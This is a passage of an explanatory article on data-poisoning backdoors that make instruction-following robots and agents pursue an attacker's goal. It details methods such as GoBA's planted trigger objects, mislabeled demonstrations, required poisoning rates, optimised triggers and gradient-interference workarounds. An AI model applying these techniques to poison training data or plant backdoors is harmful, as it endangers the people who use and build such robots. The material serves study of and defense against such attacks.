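# Poisoning attacks that change the goals language-instructed agents pursue

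## How an agent turns an instruction into a goal, and what a backdoor changes

A language-conditioned agent receives an instruction in words and takes a series of actions to carry it out. Examples include a robot arm that clears a table on request and a program that books a flight or repairs code. These agents learn from data how to turn words into actions, so anyone who can tamper with the data can change what the agent does. Poisoning means planting harmful examples in the data a model learns from. It usually produces a backdoor (or trojan), a learned behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears. The trigger may be a word in the instruction, an object on the table, text on a web page or a particular position of the robot's own arm. Until the trigger appears, the agent works about as well as an unpoisoned one, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor.

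A backdoor can make an agent carry out a whole task that its user never requested, as skillfully as it does requested tasks, whereas a backdoor in an image classifier produces a wrong label.

### From instruction to action

Most of the research concerns robot arms, simulated household agents and software agents. The arms run on vision-language-action models, each a single network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on these models, describes each output as seven numbers, of which three shift the robot's hand, three rotate it and one opens or closes the gripper. OpenVLA, an open-source model that appears in many of the attack papers, splits the range of each number into 256 bins and predicts the bins much as a language model predicts words. Vision-language-action models learn from demonstrations,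 which are recorded examples of a robot doing a task, each paired with the instruction.

Household agents plan in larger steps, such as picking up a mug. The agents in *BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) run on a vision-language model, a network that reads images and text and writes text. At every step, the model receives the user's instruction, a record of past actions and their results, the current camera view and a list of permitted actions. It then writes the next action, and a simulator executes it and returns a new view.

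*Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual loop for software agents, which have no body. A language model writes a thought, takes an action such as a search or a tool call, reads the resulting observation, and repeats these steps until it has a final answer. A trace is a recorded sequence of a software agent's observations and actions, used as training data.

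One formula covers all of these. Write $\ell$ for the instruction, $o_t$ for what the agent observes at step $t$, and $h_t$ for the history of earlier steps (which many robot models leave out). The policy $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, is the learned function that picks the agent's next action:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid \ell, h_t, o_t)$$

Here the instruction and the scene together imply the goal, which has no symbol of its own. "Put the bowl on the plate" specifies a goal only if the scene contains a bowl and a plate, and if there are two bowls, the policy has to choose one. Linking words to particular objects, places or files is called grounding. Testers usually define the goal as a condition on the final state of the run, such as the bowl resting on the plate. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues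 (2026) check two such conditions at the end of the same run, one for the user's task and one for the attacker's.

They also point out that the policy of a robot of this kind receives the instruction again every time it plans, and that each movement changes the next camera image. Reaching, grasping, lifting, carrying and releasing must all serve the same goal. A long series of well-ordered movements towards the wrong plate is therefore strong evidence of a new goal, while a single wrong movement is weak evidence.

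### The backdoored policy

Let $\hat t$ be the first step at which the trigger is visible. Zhan and colleagues define the policy that an attacker wants as follows (with the notation adapted):

$$\tilde\pi(\,\cdot \mid \ell, h_t, o_t) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\text{user}}(\,\cdot \mid \ell, h_t, o_t), & t < \hat t \\ \pi^{\text{attacker}}(\,\cdot \mid \ell, h_t, o_t), & t \ge \hat t \end{cases}$$

If the trigger never appears, the top line holds and the agent pursues the user's goal. Once the trigger has appeared, the bottom line holds for the rest of the run, even if the agent turns around and the trigger drops out of view. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a paper on defending reinforcement-learning agents, has a version without this persistence, in which the policy approximates the clean policy on any input without the trigger and the attacker's policy on any input with it. Both versions describe the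 attacker's aim. A trained network only approximates it, and can miss a trigger or switch when there is none.

Ordinary training is enough to produce such a policy. Suppose a dataset holds $N$ clean examples and $M$ poisoned ones. The poisoning rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned, is $M/(N+M)$. Li and colleagues write the training objective as a sum over the clean set $D_c$ and the poisoned set $D_b$, where $x$ is an image with its instruction, $a$ is the recorded action and $f_\theta$ is the model's probability for that action:

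$$\min_\theta\; -\mathbb{E}_{D_c}\big[\log f_\theta(a_c \mid x_c)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D_b}\big[\log f_\theta(a_b \mid x_b)\big]$$

The left term falls as the model improves at the user's tasks, and the right term falls as it improves at the attacker's. Only the poisoned examples contain the trigger, so a network with enough capacity can lower both terms, and the trigger is the feature that best predicts whether the next action serves the user or the attacker.

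Clean training examples can interfere with implanting a backdoor. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the weight changes computed from clean and poisoned examples in a robot model at a poisoning rate of 1%. The two conflicted in 68% of comparisons. With 99 clean examples for every poisoned one, the clean examples tend to have more influence, which is one reason weak backdoors are common at low poisoning rates.

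### Disruption, addition, replacement

A triggered agent behaves in one of three ways. In task disruption, it fails the user's task without pursuing another specific task. In an added action, it completes the user's task but also does something for the attacker. In goal replacement, it carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's.

*TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in robots, illustrates several attacks on a simulated arm given the same instruction, to put a tin of soup and some tomato sauce in a basket. Under the attack from *BadVLA* (2025), the arm wandered away from the objects. Under DropVLA, it approached a correct object and then its gripper opened. Both are examples of task disruption. Under GoBA, which uses a planted object as its trigger, the arm grasped that object and carried it off, which is goal replacement.

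Added actions arise most naturally in software, where a job has many intermediate steps that nobody looks at. In an example from Yang and colleagues' 2024 paper, an agent asked for a translation always uses the one translation tool the attacker favours. The translation is correct, so a user who checks only the result sees nothing wrong.

The labels in the literature don't exactly match these three. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) sorts effects into untargeted deviation, targeted hijacking and temporal drift. In recent robot papers, "targeted" generally means that the attacker chose a whole task, but in older work it can mean that the attacker chose one button press.

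### Ways in

Prompt injection can look like a backdoor from outside, but it doesn't alter the model. The attacker puts text where an agent will read it during its work, and the model follows it. Huang and colleagues make the corresponding distinction for robots, separating attacks that change only the images or instructions reaching a model in use from backdoors, which are in the model's parameters. If the injected text is on a web page, deleting the page ends the attack, but a backdoor remains in every copy of the model. The two are easiest to confuse when a backdoor's trigger is also text on a web page. Even then, injected text has to convey what the attacker wants done, while a trigger can be meaningless because the task is already in the model's weights.

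An attacker can influence an agent's weights at several points. The earliest is pretraining, when a language model learns to predict large amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where attackers can also post. Many developers start from a base model that someone else has released and may have altered. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, notes that backdoors in such models can persist through later adaptation and carry over to new tasks. An attacker can also tamper with the fine-tuning data, the smaller collection of demonstrations or traces that turns a general model into an agent.

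Finally, an attacker can poison the environment where developers collect those traces. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) treats this as the new risk that agents bring. Developers often let an existing "teacher" agent work on real websites and tools, record what it does, and train the new agent on the recordings. An attacker who controls one of those websites can lead the teacher into bad behaviour without touching the dataset, and the developer unknowingly records that behaviour as training data.

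Post-training, which follows pretraining, takes three main forms. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce recorded actions, given the instruction and the observations that came before them. Preference training compares two candidate actions for the same situation and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Reinforcement learning lets the agent act, scores the results with a numerical reward, and makes actions that led to high reward more likely. An attacker can tamper with the recorded actions, the choice of preferred action, or the reward.

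How much control the attacker has matters as much as where they have it. Some attacks only add examples to a dataset that someone else will train on, while others assume that the attacker runs the training. Huang and colleagues reached a high success rate with 1% poisoned data, but they also optimised the trigger's appearance against the model and changed how the model learned from the poisoned examples. Their result doesn't show that an attacker who can only add bad demonstrations to a public dataset would do as well at 1%.

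### Counting successes

Suppose a tester shows a backdoored robot its trigger in 100 runs. The robot fails the user's task in 95 runs and completes the attacker's in 60. The task-failure rate is 95%, and the target success rate, the share of triggered runs in which the robot completes the attacker's whole task, is 60%. In at least 35 runs, the robot completes neither task. Papers report an attack success rate, the share of triggered runs that count as successful attacks. For this robot, it could be 95% or 60%, depending on which outcome counts as success.

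Neither number measures the clean success rate, the share of runs without a trigger in which the robot completes the user's task. Measuring it takes separate runs. A baseline also takes separate runs, because robots without a backdoor fail too, and counting failures alone would attribute those failures to the attack. Much of the testing uses LIBERO, a simulated robot-arm benchmark with four suites of ten instructed tasks. Huang and colleagues put their trigger object in front of an OpenVLA model with no backdoor, and it failed 32.3% of the time on average across the suites and 56% of the time on the suite with the longest tasks.

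The gap in the invented case also appears in experiments. When Huang and colleagues ran GoBA at a 1% poisoning rate, the triggered robot failed the user's task in 94.2% of runs on one suite and completed the attacker's in 35.6%. Their own, stronger attack made a physical arm fail 72 of 80 user tasks and complete 46 of 80 attacker tasks. Breaking the runs into stages helps explain the shortfall. In simulation, the arm nearly always went for the attacker's object, even under the weaker attacks, which failed later, often between lifting the object and letting go of it. A low target success rate can therefore mean that the robot has switched to the attacker's goal but isn't practised enough to reach it.

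Li and colleagues used three attack success rates in one benchmark because the attacks they collected had different aims. The first was the share of runs in which the robot failed its task, the second the share in which it stood still throughout, and the third the share in which it performed the attacker's full sequence of movements. On OpenVLA, BadVLA averaged between 98% and 100% on the failure measure, depending on the trigger, while Li and colleagues' own attack averaged 75% on the full-sequence measure, which is much harder to achieve.

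*BadVLA* itself reports a more elaborate quantity. Let $SR_w$ and $SR_{w/o}$ be the backdoored model's success rates on the user's task with and without the trigger, and let the same symbols with hats stand for a clean model:

$$\text{ASR} = \min\left(1,\ \left(1 - \frac{SR_w}{\widehat{SR}_w}\right)\cdot\frac{SR_{w/o}}{\widehat{SR}_{w/o}}\right)\cdot 100\%$$

The left factor is large when the trigger makes the robot fail, and the right factor is large when the backdoor does little harm without the trigger. The formula has a cap at 1 because a backdoored model occasionally beats the clean one when the trigger is absent. On the long-task suite, with a patch of pixels as the trigger, the clean model succeeded 96.7% of the time. The backdoored model succeeded 95.0% of the time without the trigger and never with it. The left factor is therefore 1, and the score is 95.0/96.7, or 98.2%.

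A robot that freezes when it sees the trigger would also score 98.2% if it worked equally well the rest of the time, because its success rate with the trigger is also zero. So would one that flails or one that completes a task for the attacker. For the invented robot, suppose a clean version succeeds in 90% of runs with or without the trigger, and the backdoored one in 88% without it. The formula gives $(1 - 5/90)\cdot(88/90)$, or about 92%. The 60 runs in which the attacker got what they wanted don't appear in the calculation.

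Measuring disruption suits this attack reasonably well, since the paper's conclusion calls it untargeted. The method trains the part of the network that processes images so that pictures with the trigger produce internal features quite unlike those of clean pictures (their similarity fell from 0.98 to 0.21 on a scale where 1 means the same direction). It then trains the rest of the network on clean data only, and neither stage supplies another task. When the trigger appears, the part that chooses movements receives features unlike those it was trained on, and the arm drifts off course.

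### Before agents took instructions

Backdoors in agents are older than agents that read instructions. The early experiments used reinforcement-learning agents, each with a single goal fixed by its reward. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) poisoned agents that play Atari video games. They put a small patch in the corner of some training frames and adjusted the reward on those frames, poisoning 20,000 of 80 million states, or 0.025%. With the patch on screen, the agents made the attacker's chosen move 99% to 100% of the time. In Breakout, a backdoored agent lost a life after an average of 24 game states once the patch appeared, against 723 for a clean agent. A "targeted" attack here makes the agent repeat a single move and lose, without pursuing any other goal. *BACKDOORL* (2021) extended disruption to two-player contests, where certain movements by the opponent trigger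 a policy that loses as fast as it can.

A month after that paper, Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, defined a trigger as something in the agent's observation that makes it "behave with an alternative goal". In one experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid to a goal square without stepping in lava. When the lava squares formed a particular pattern, training rewarded the agent only for walking into the pattern. The trained agent reached the goal square in 97 of 100 runs without the pattern and went to the pattern in 94 of 100 runs with it. Ashcraft and Karra treated this as ordinary multitask learning, with the clean and triggered behaviours as separate tasks. They also chose a trigger that the grid could produce by itself, which they suspected would be harder to detect because detectors tend to look for anomalies.

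In *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) trained a network with a memory to cross a grid full of holes to the user's corner, or to the adversary's corner if a trigger had appeared, even for a single step. On one size of grid, the agent reached the user's corner in 96.2% of runs without the trigger and the adversary's corner in 99.4% of runs with it. A few memory cells moved to new values when the trigger appeared and stayed there. Changing such cells by hand sent the agent to the other corner, and it still avoided the holes as well as before, so the destination was separable from the skill of getting there. On a large empty grid, unlike anything in training, the same cells drifted to their triggered values without a trigger, and the agent headed for the adversary's corner in every run.

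### The destination word

A robot model that reads instructions is far larger than that network, and its destination changes with every request. In June 2026 Puthumanaillam and colleagues found a comparable weakness in such models without poisoning them. The models' weights stayed fixed, and the attacker could only change a few characters of the instruction, without naming the place where the attacker wanted the object to go. They searched for effective changes by trying candidates on the model itself. Across nine robot models, between 83% and 97.5% of the attacks succeeded, meaning that the attacker's end condition held and the user's did not. They counted only cases in which the model could do both tasks when asked plainly.

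They then traced one such attack through π0.5, a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The user wanted a bowl on the stove and the attacker wanted it on the plate. The researchers ran the model on the altered instruction and replaced its internal activity with what the correct instruction would have produced, one piece of a word and one layer of the network at a time, then measured how the robot's first movements changed. Replacing the activity at the destination word removed the pull towards the plate, while replacing it at "put" or "bowl" did very little, so the network's internal representation of the destination word was steering the arm.

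The set-up partly explains this result. The altered letters were in the destination word, so the internal activity was bound to differ most there. The trace also covers only one model and only the opening movements of a run. But the result agrees with what Yang and colleagues saw in their grid agent in 2019, and together the two suggest that a backdoor could replace a goal by changing only the destination, without changing how the robot grasps and carries. Neither experiment tested this on a poisoned robot model.

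Puthumanaillam and colleagues also tested a defense against their attack on the instruction, replacing each incoming instruction with the nearest one on a list of known tasks. This reduced the attack's success against π0.5 from 95.1% to 7.4% on one LIBERO suite. The same defense would fail against many backdoors, such as those triggered by an object in front of the camera, because the instruction is already correct and repairing it would not stop the attack.

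## A planted object that gives a robot arm a different task

An attacker can make a robot arm pick up the wrong object without access to its model. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* with an attack called GoBA. The attacker only adds a small number of recorded demonstrations to a dataset, for instance by publishing the dataset online. Someone else then chooses a model and trains it on that data in the usual way. The robot follows instructions normally until a particular object appears in the scene. It then picks up that object and puts it where the attacker wanted, whatever the user asked for.

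### Ordinary recordings of the wrong task

LIBERO includes 50 clean demonstrations of each task. Zhou and colleagues recorded 12 more per task across all four suites and called the collection BadLIBERO. Human operators steered the simulated arm with a 3D mouse, following the same procedure as the original LIBERO recordings. In the main version, a box with a toxic-substance label stands among the usual objects, and the operator uses the arm to pick it up and set it down on the right side of the work surface.

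Each recording is stored with the instruction for the clean task. On the project's web page, Zhou and colleagues show one case in which the user asks the robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and another in which the user wants soup and tomato sauce put in a basket. In both, the arm moves the box instead. The instructions are worded normally and the movements are well executed, so a person checking the recordings would have to compare each instruction with what the arm does to notice the mismatch.

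If the stored instruction is to put the soup in the basket, the poisoned dataset holds 50 recordings in which the arm goes to the soup and five or six in which it goes to the box. The network can predict which way the arm will move from the box, which appears in every poisoned recording and no clean one, but not from the instruction, which is the same in all of them. The other nine tasks in the suite follow the same pattern, and the arm makes the same movement whenever the box is present. A network therefore fits the data better if it lets the box outweigh the instruction. The clean recordings don't correct this, because none of them shows the arm ignoring the box and doing the instructed task.

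Zhou and colleagues looked for signs of this inside OpenVLA by mapping its attention, the weights a network uses to combine information from different parts of its input. The trigger in these tests was a packet of cookies. When the cookies appeared, attention from the word "soup" moved off the soup and onto the cookies in the backdoored model, but not in an unpoisoned one. When the packet slipped out of the gripper in one run, attention stayed on it and the arm tried again. The backdoor failed in another run, where attention was split between the soup and the cookies at the start and faded from the cookies as the gripper moved towards the soup.

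These maps come from a few runs and cover only the first layer of the network. Zhou and colleagues also did not change the attention to see whether the movement changed, the kind of test Puthumanaillam's team ran on the destination word. The maps are consistent with the explanation above but do not prove it.

### What the backdoored arms did

Zhou and colleagues trained two models, OpenVLA and π0, on data in which poisoned recordings made up 10%. OpenVLA predicts its binned numbers one after another, while π0, an earlier relative of π0.5, starts from random numbers and refines them into a short stretch of smooth movement. They sorted the triggered runs into three levels. At level 1 ("nothing to do"), the gripper touches no object. At level 2 ("try to do"), it touches the attacker's object but fails to pick it up or place it correctly. At level 3 ("success to do"), it completes the attacker's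 task, so the level 3 figure is the target success rate.

The table shows how often each model completed the user's task with no trigger present, before and after poisoning, and how often it completed the attacker's task when the trigger was present. All figures are percentages of runs.

| LIBERO suite | π0, user's task | π0, attacker's task | OpenVLA, user's task | OpenVLA, attacker's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
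| Spatial (object positions vary) | 96.8 → 97.5 | 95.1 | 84.7 → 86.0 | 57.9 |
| Object (objects vary) | 98.8 → 99.1 | 98.1 | 88.4 → 92.9 | 63.1 |
| Goal (jobs vary) | 95.8 → 95.5 | 97.0 | 79.2 → 80.5 | 53.0 |
| Long (jobs with several parts) | 85.2 → 87.3 | 97.9 | 53.7 → 58.9 | 59.6 |

On average, π0 completed the attacker's task in 97.0% of triggered runs and OpenVLA in 58.4%. Neither model's overall performance on the user's tasks fell, and the small gains may just be variation between training runs.

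OpenVLA's figure is lower mostly because its arm often reached the attacker's object but failed to finish the task. Another 37% of its triggered runs ended at level 2, so its gripper reached the object in about 96% of runs. Contact is only a rough sign that the model was pursuing the attacker's task, since an arm can also bump into things. The attacker's task is the same simple job in every suite, moving one object to one place, which helps explain why both models completed it more often than the user's task on the suite with the longest jobs.

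One of BadVLA's triggers is also an object, a red mug, but it only makes the arm drift until the task fails, and the attacker runs the training. *BadVLA* leaves targeted attacks to future work. It also reports an attempt at plain data poisoning, which paired images containing the trigger with random movements. The resulting models failed every task, with or without the trigger. Five months later, GoBA succeeded by poisoning only the data. The most likely reason is that each of its poisoned recordings shows a complete and sensible movement, which a network can learn the same way it learns the clean ones, whereas random movements have no pattern to learn.

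Zhou and colleagues also scored GoBA with BadVLA's formula, which gives higher scores for failing the user's task. On OpenVLA, GoBA averaged 99.6%, compared with 96.2% for BadVLA with a pixel patch and 97.8% with the mug. The same GoBA models completed the attacker's task in 58.4% of runs.

### Which object, and which part of the task

In a pick-and-place job, an attacker could replace the object to pick up, the place to put it, or both. Zhou and colleagues used the cookies as the trigger and trained OpenVLA on three versions of the poisoned recordings for the Object suite. When the arm in the recordings carried the cookies to a new place, the trained robot completed the attacker's task in 62.3% of triggered runs. When the recorded arm carried the cookies to the basket, where the user's object should have gone, the robot completed the attacker's task in 60.1% of triggered runs.

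In the remaining version, the cookies were meant to change only the destination, so the arm would pick up the user's object and take it to the new place. The grid agent of 2019 and the work on π0.5 had suggested that this kind of backdoor was possible. It worked in 49.3% of triggered runs. In 29.6% the gripper touched nothing, which is odd because the clean and poisoned recordings both begin by reaching for the same object, and Zhou and colleagues don't explain it. They class this version as a failed attack, which seems too harsh, because in their test of trigger size they describe a rate of 52.0% on the same destination-only task as a success. Changing only the destination does appear to be harder than giving the arm a new object to fetch, at least for OpenVLA with this much data.

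The packet's size made little difference as long as it matched the size used in training. The researchers shrank the packet to 0.1% of its volume, about a tenth of its normal width, height and depth, and enlarged it to 337.5%. Target success stayed between 47.7% and 54.9%, and was slightly higher for the two smaller packets. A robot trained with one size generally ignored the others, though the robot trained on the largest packet also responded to the normal one.

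Colour mattered more. The original wrapping gave 62.3%, black 66.7%, a random speckled pattern 73.1% and plain white 77.3%. Robots trained on the original wrapping often responded to the speckled one, and vice versa, but this did not happen with the plain colours. The backdoor was therefore tied to some aspect of the packet's appearance rather than to the general idea of cookies.

The operators had found a mug easiest to grasp, the cookies harder and a knife hardest, and the robot had similar trouble. With a knife as the trigger, it completed the attacker's task in only 25.6% of runs, and in another 59.0% it touched the knife but didn't finish. The completion rate understates the danger, because the robot reached for the knife in about 85% of runs.

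Extra copies of the trigger packet lowered target success. Adding a second packet far from the first reduced it from 62.3% to 55.0%, and adding a third close to the first reduced it to 27.2%. In some of these runs the arm swung back and forth between packets, and in others it picked one up and then froze. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a packet near the original spot made the scene look as if the arm had not picked anything up yet. That would make sense for a policy that chooses each movement from the current image and keeps no record of what it has done.

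### Counting the poisoned demonstrations

Percentages hide how few recordings an attacker needs. With $N$ clean demonstrations, a poisoning rate $p$ corresponds to

$$M = \frac{p}{1-p}\,N$$

poisoned ones. At 10% that is 5.6 beside the 50 clean recordings of one task, or about 55 for a suite of ten tasks. At 2% it is one per task. At 1% it is about five for the whole suite of 500, so half the tasks have none.

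Zhou and colleagues tested these three rates and found target success of 84.9% at 10%, 66.5% at 2% and 22.9% at 1%. At 2%, a single poisoned recording per task was enough for the attack to work about two times in three. At 1%, only half of the tasks had a poisoned recording, and the backdoor worked only on those, so its success rate on them must have been around 46%. This limits the earlier explanation, because with so few examples the network learned exceptions to particular instructions rather than a general rule that the object overrides any instruction.

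BackdoorVLA, the attack that Li and colleagues built for their AttackVLA benchmark, uses two triggers together: an object in the scene and a short phrase in the instruction. It replaces the recorded movement with one taken at random from another demonstration in the benchmark. With 4% of the data poisoned, the robots performed the attacker's full sequence in 75% of triggered runs on OpenVLA, 52% on SpatialVLA (another open-source robot model) and 48% on π0-fast, a version of π0 that encodes movements differently. Across the three models, the success rate averaged 58.4% overall, 81.5% on the Object suite and 28.1% on the long tasks. Li and colleagues think the long tasks were too varied for a few poisoned samples to cover.

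Adding the object to the phrase did not help. On average, the phrase alone worked in 66.7% of runs and the object alone in 46.2%, with the combination in between. The gap between phrase and object was widest for OpenVLA on the Goal suite, where the phrase worked every time and the object in 5.3% of runs. But a phrase is less convenient for an attacker because it has to get into the user's instruction, while an object only has to be left on the table.

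More poison usually strengthened the backdoor, but not evenly. On OpenVLA, BackdoorVLA's target success averaged 61.1% at a 2% poisoning rate, 75.4% at 4% and 75.7% at 10%. The small gain above 4% came from the long tasks, which rose from 19.2% to 49.4% while the other suites fell. With longer training, target success rose and then declined. Li and colleagues think this was probably because further training strengthened the model's reliance on the clean data.

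The amount of poison needed also depends on how much the robot has to learn. In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) implanted a single action, opening the gripper, so that the arm drops whatever it is holding. They poisoned 0.31% of the recordings, or one or two of the 432 in their dataset, and had no access to the model. With a visual trigger, 98.7% to 99.8% of attacks succeeded across the poisoning rates they tried, meaning the gripper opened within a twentieth of a second of simulated time. The robots kept more than 98% of their normal performance.

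Opening the gripper changes one of the seven numbers in OpenVLA's output for a moment. The arm doesn't have to find a new object, grasp it, carry it and let go in the right place, with each step depending on the last. That difference probably explains most of the gap between DropVLA's near-perfect score at 0.31% and GoBA's 22.9% at 1%. (Xu and colleagues also found phrases unreliable as triggers at such low rates, the opposite of what Li and colleagues saw at 4%, and adding a phrase to their visual trigger brought no clear benefit.)

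### One in a hundred

In November 2026 Huang and colleagues tested how well an attacker could replace a whole task at a poisoning rate of 1%. They compared their own method with GoBA and the two-trigger version of BackdoorVLA on four models, using the same base object and target movements. In most cases the attacker's task was to pick up a planted object and put it on a plate or in a basket. The table shows average target success over the four LIBERO suites, in per cent. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that outputs several movements at once.

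| Model | GoBA | BackdoorVLA, both triggers | Huang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7.7 | 10.6 | 75.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 17.2 | 16.8 | 79.0 |
| π0 | 13.3 | 17.9 | 78.3 |
| π0.5 | 13.9 | 16.6 | 80.3 |

Their method averaged 78.2%. It also harmed the user's tasks less, lowering clean success by an average of 3.8 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for GoBA and 9.6 for BackdoorVLA. The largest drop was GoBA's on the long suite with OpenVLA-OFT, where clean success was 58.2%, compared with a published 94.5% for the unpoisoned model. A backdoor that lowers clean success this much is not well hidden, because ordinary testing would show that something had gone wrong.

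GoBA did worse here than in its creators' own test at 1%, which may be partly because Huang and colleagues defined success more strictly. On the Spatial suite, they required the planted cup to rest near the centre of the plate, almost motionless, for 12 consecutive steps after the gripper let go. With GoBA on OpenVLA-OFT, the share of runs still on course fell by 49.8 percentage points between lifting the cup and releasing it. With BackdoorVLA, it fell by 45.0 points between release and stable placement, so many of those arms put the cup down, but not well enough to count.

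### Why rare poison gets drowned out

Clean and poisoned examples conflict, as Huang and colleagues measured, because they share an instruction and most of the image but require different movements. Chen, Long and colleagues (2026) call this gradient interference in *ATAAT*. A gradient is the direction of change in the weights that alters the error fastest.

A rough calculation shows why the poisoning rate matters so much. Let $g_c$ and $g_p$ be the average gradients from clean and poisoned examples, and $\varphi$ the angle between them. An average training step follows the mixture $(1-p)\,g_c + p\,g_p$. To a first approximation, it reduces the error on the poisoned examples only if

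$$\frac{\lVert g_p\rVert}{\lVert g_c\rVert} > \frac{1-p}{p}\,(-\cos\varphi).$$

Huang and colleagues measured an average cosine of −0.103 on OpenVLA-OFT, a mild conflict. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the right-hand side is 0.93, so the backdoor makes progress even if the poisoned gradient is slightly smaller than the clean one. At 1%, the right-hand side is 10.2, so the poisoned gradient has to be about ten times as large as the clean one. The calculation simplifies real training, where the angle varies from step to step and the software rescales the gradients. But it suggests why cutting the poison tenfold can weaken a backdoor by much more than tenfold, because most steps may start to undo what the poisoned examples taught.

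Chen and colleagues measured a stronger conflict, with a cosine of about −0.4, when they adapted BadVLA to a setting where the attacker has less control. They conclude that interference makes ordinary poisoning fail on robot models. In their comparisons, the older attacks they adapted left robots that could complete at most 17.5% of the user's tasks when 5% of the data was poisoned. GoBA and BackdoorVLA caused no such collapse with 10% and 4% of the data poisoned, respectively. Interference does occur, but it does not rule out poisoning with coherent recordings at moderate rates.

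### What the stronger attack requires

Huang and colleagues address the shortage of examples and the conflict between updates separately. First, they hold the robot model fixed and adjust the planted object's surface, size and position by computer, so that the model attends more to it and less to the user's object. Then they train the model with two sets of additional weights, one on clean recordings and the other on poisoned ones. They correct the poisoned updates where these would damage normal behaviour, then merge both sets of weights into the model.

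The object overrode instructions that it had never been paired with, which did not happen with GoBA at the same rate. On OpenVLA-OFT's Spatial suite, the five poisoned recordings came from five of the ten tasks, yet the robot completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of triggered runs over all ten. It must therefore have succeeded in at least 72.8% of runs on the other five tasks, even if it succeeded every time on the poisoned ones.

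To do this, the attacker needs the model's weights to design the object and must run the training to separate and merge the updates. A company hired to train a robot could do both, as could someone who publishes a finished model for others to download. Such an attacker needs to poison only 1% of the data, but has little reason to use so little unless more would damage normal performance. For an attacker who controls only the data, the relevant figures at 1% are GoBA's, which were 22.9% in Zhou and colleagues' test and between 7.7% and 17.2% in Huang and colleagues'.

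On OpenVLA-OFT, the new method also started from a model already trained at length on the clean tasks, while GoBA and BackdoorVLA started from the general-purpose base model. This could explain some of the difference in clean success.

Even so, an attacker who can only contribute training data might get part of the benefit. When Huang and colleagues removed parts of their method, the special training with an ordinary object reached 20.4%, while the optimised object with ordinary shared training reached 68.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from the look and placement of the object. Designing the object requires the model's weights, but the weights of OpenVLA and π0 are public, so an attacker could design one by guessing which model a developer would start from. Huang and colleagues did not test this, and they ran all of the training themselves.

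Chen and colleagues tested an attacker who can only tamper with the training data. Their poisoned images contain a visible trigger and faint changes that reduce the conflict with clean examples during training. The attacker computes these changes with a publicly available image-recognition network. At a 5% poisoning rate, they report attack success of 83.5% on the Spatial suite and 85.9% on Object, with clean success of 88.8% and 90.1%. Without the faint changes, attack success on the long suite fell from 84.7% to 3.2%. The attack also depends on which public network the attacker chooses. Attack success on Spatial dropped to 22.7% and 14.2% with two networks trained on images alone rather than on images paired with text.

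These scores are hard to compare with GoBA's because Chen and colleagues require the model only to output a chosen action, which is easier than completing a whole task. Their poisoning rate is also five times that of the November 2026 study. The result does suggest that an attacker who controls only the data can do better than plain recordings allow, but nobody has yet shown that such an attacker can reliably replace a whole task at a 1% poisoning rate.

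### On physical arms

Zhou and colleagues ran all of their GoBA tests in LIBERO, so the triggers are physical objects only in the sense that the simulator treats them as solid. The evidence from real robots comes from the later attacks.

Li and colleagues tested BackdoorVLA on a Franka arm running π0-fast. The normal task was to put a blue cup on a plate. They trained two backdoored models. When the triggers appeared, one put a piece of fried chicken in a rubbish bin and the other put it on the plate. Over 200 trials, the arm completed the attacker's task half of the time, close to the same model's 48% average in simulation. Its clean success rate was 60%. They also tested an earlier version of the gripper-opening attack from *DropVLA* on the same arm. Its success rate on this model was above 90% in simulation but 20% on the real arm.

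Huang and colleagues used a smaller arm, an AgileX PiPER, running π0.5. The training data for each of four tasks had 200 clean recordings and two poisoned ones. The trigger was an extra blue cup on the table, and the attack was meant to make the arm put that cup on a white plate without first grasping any of the objects in the user's task. This worked in 46 of 80 trials, so the true success rate is plausibly between about 47% and 68%. Without the cup, the backdoored model completed the user's task in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 of 80 for a model with no backdoor.

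In both experiments, the arm completed the attacker's task about as often as the user's on average, but the rates varied by task. In Huang and colleagues' hardest task, the user asked the arm to put a toy apple in a bowl and then do a further step with a tray. The backdoored arm completed this task in 30% of clean trials, but it moved the attacker's cup to the plate in 70% of triggered trials. When the user wanted only the apple in the bowl, the arm completed the user's task in 70% of clean trials and the attacker's in 40% of triggered trials, and the trigger still made it fail the user's task in all 20 trials.

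## A household agent that drops its task for another plan

Unlike a robot arm at a table, which sees its trigger at close range and from a limited range of angles, a household agent moves through rooms and may first see its trigger far away, partly hidden or at the edge of the picture. Zhan and colleagues designed BEAT, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, to implant a backdoor that still works under those conditions. In their main example, a user asks the agent to clean a room. When a knife comes into view, the agent stops cleaning, picks up the knife and puts it on the sofa.

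Earlier work had used everyday objects as triggers, but for a much simpler response. In *Everyday Object Meets Vision-and-Language Navigation Agent via Backdoor*, He, Chen and colleagues (2024) backdoored agents that follow written directions through scanned houses. In every triggered run of the main tests, the agents stopped when they saw a yoga ball, a certain wall painting or a certain door. Stopping takes one action and only disrupts the user's task. The agent in BEAT has to reach the knife, pick it up, carry it to the sofa and put it down, all with the user's instruction still in its prompt. BEAT's successful attacks took nine steps on average.

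### The trigger step

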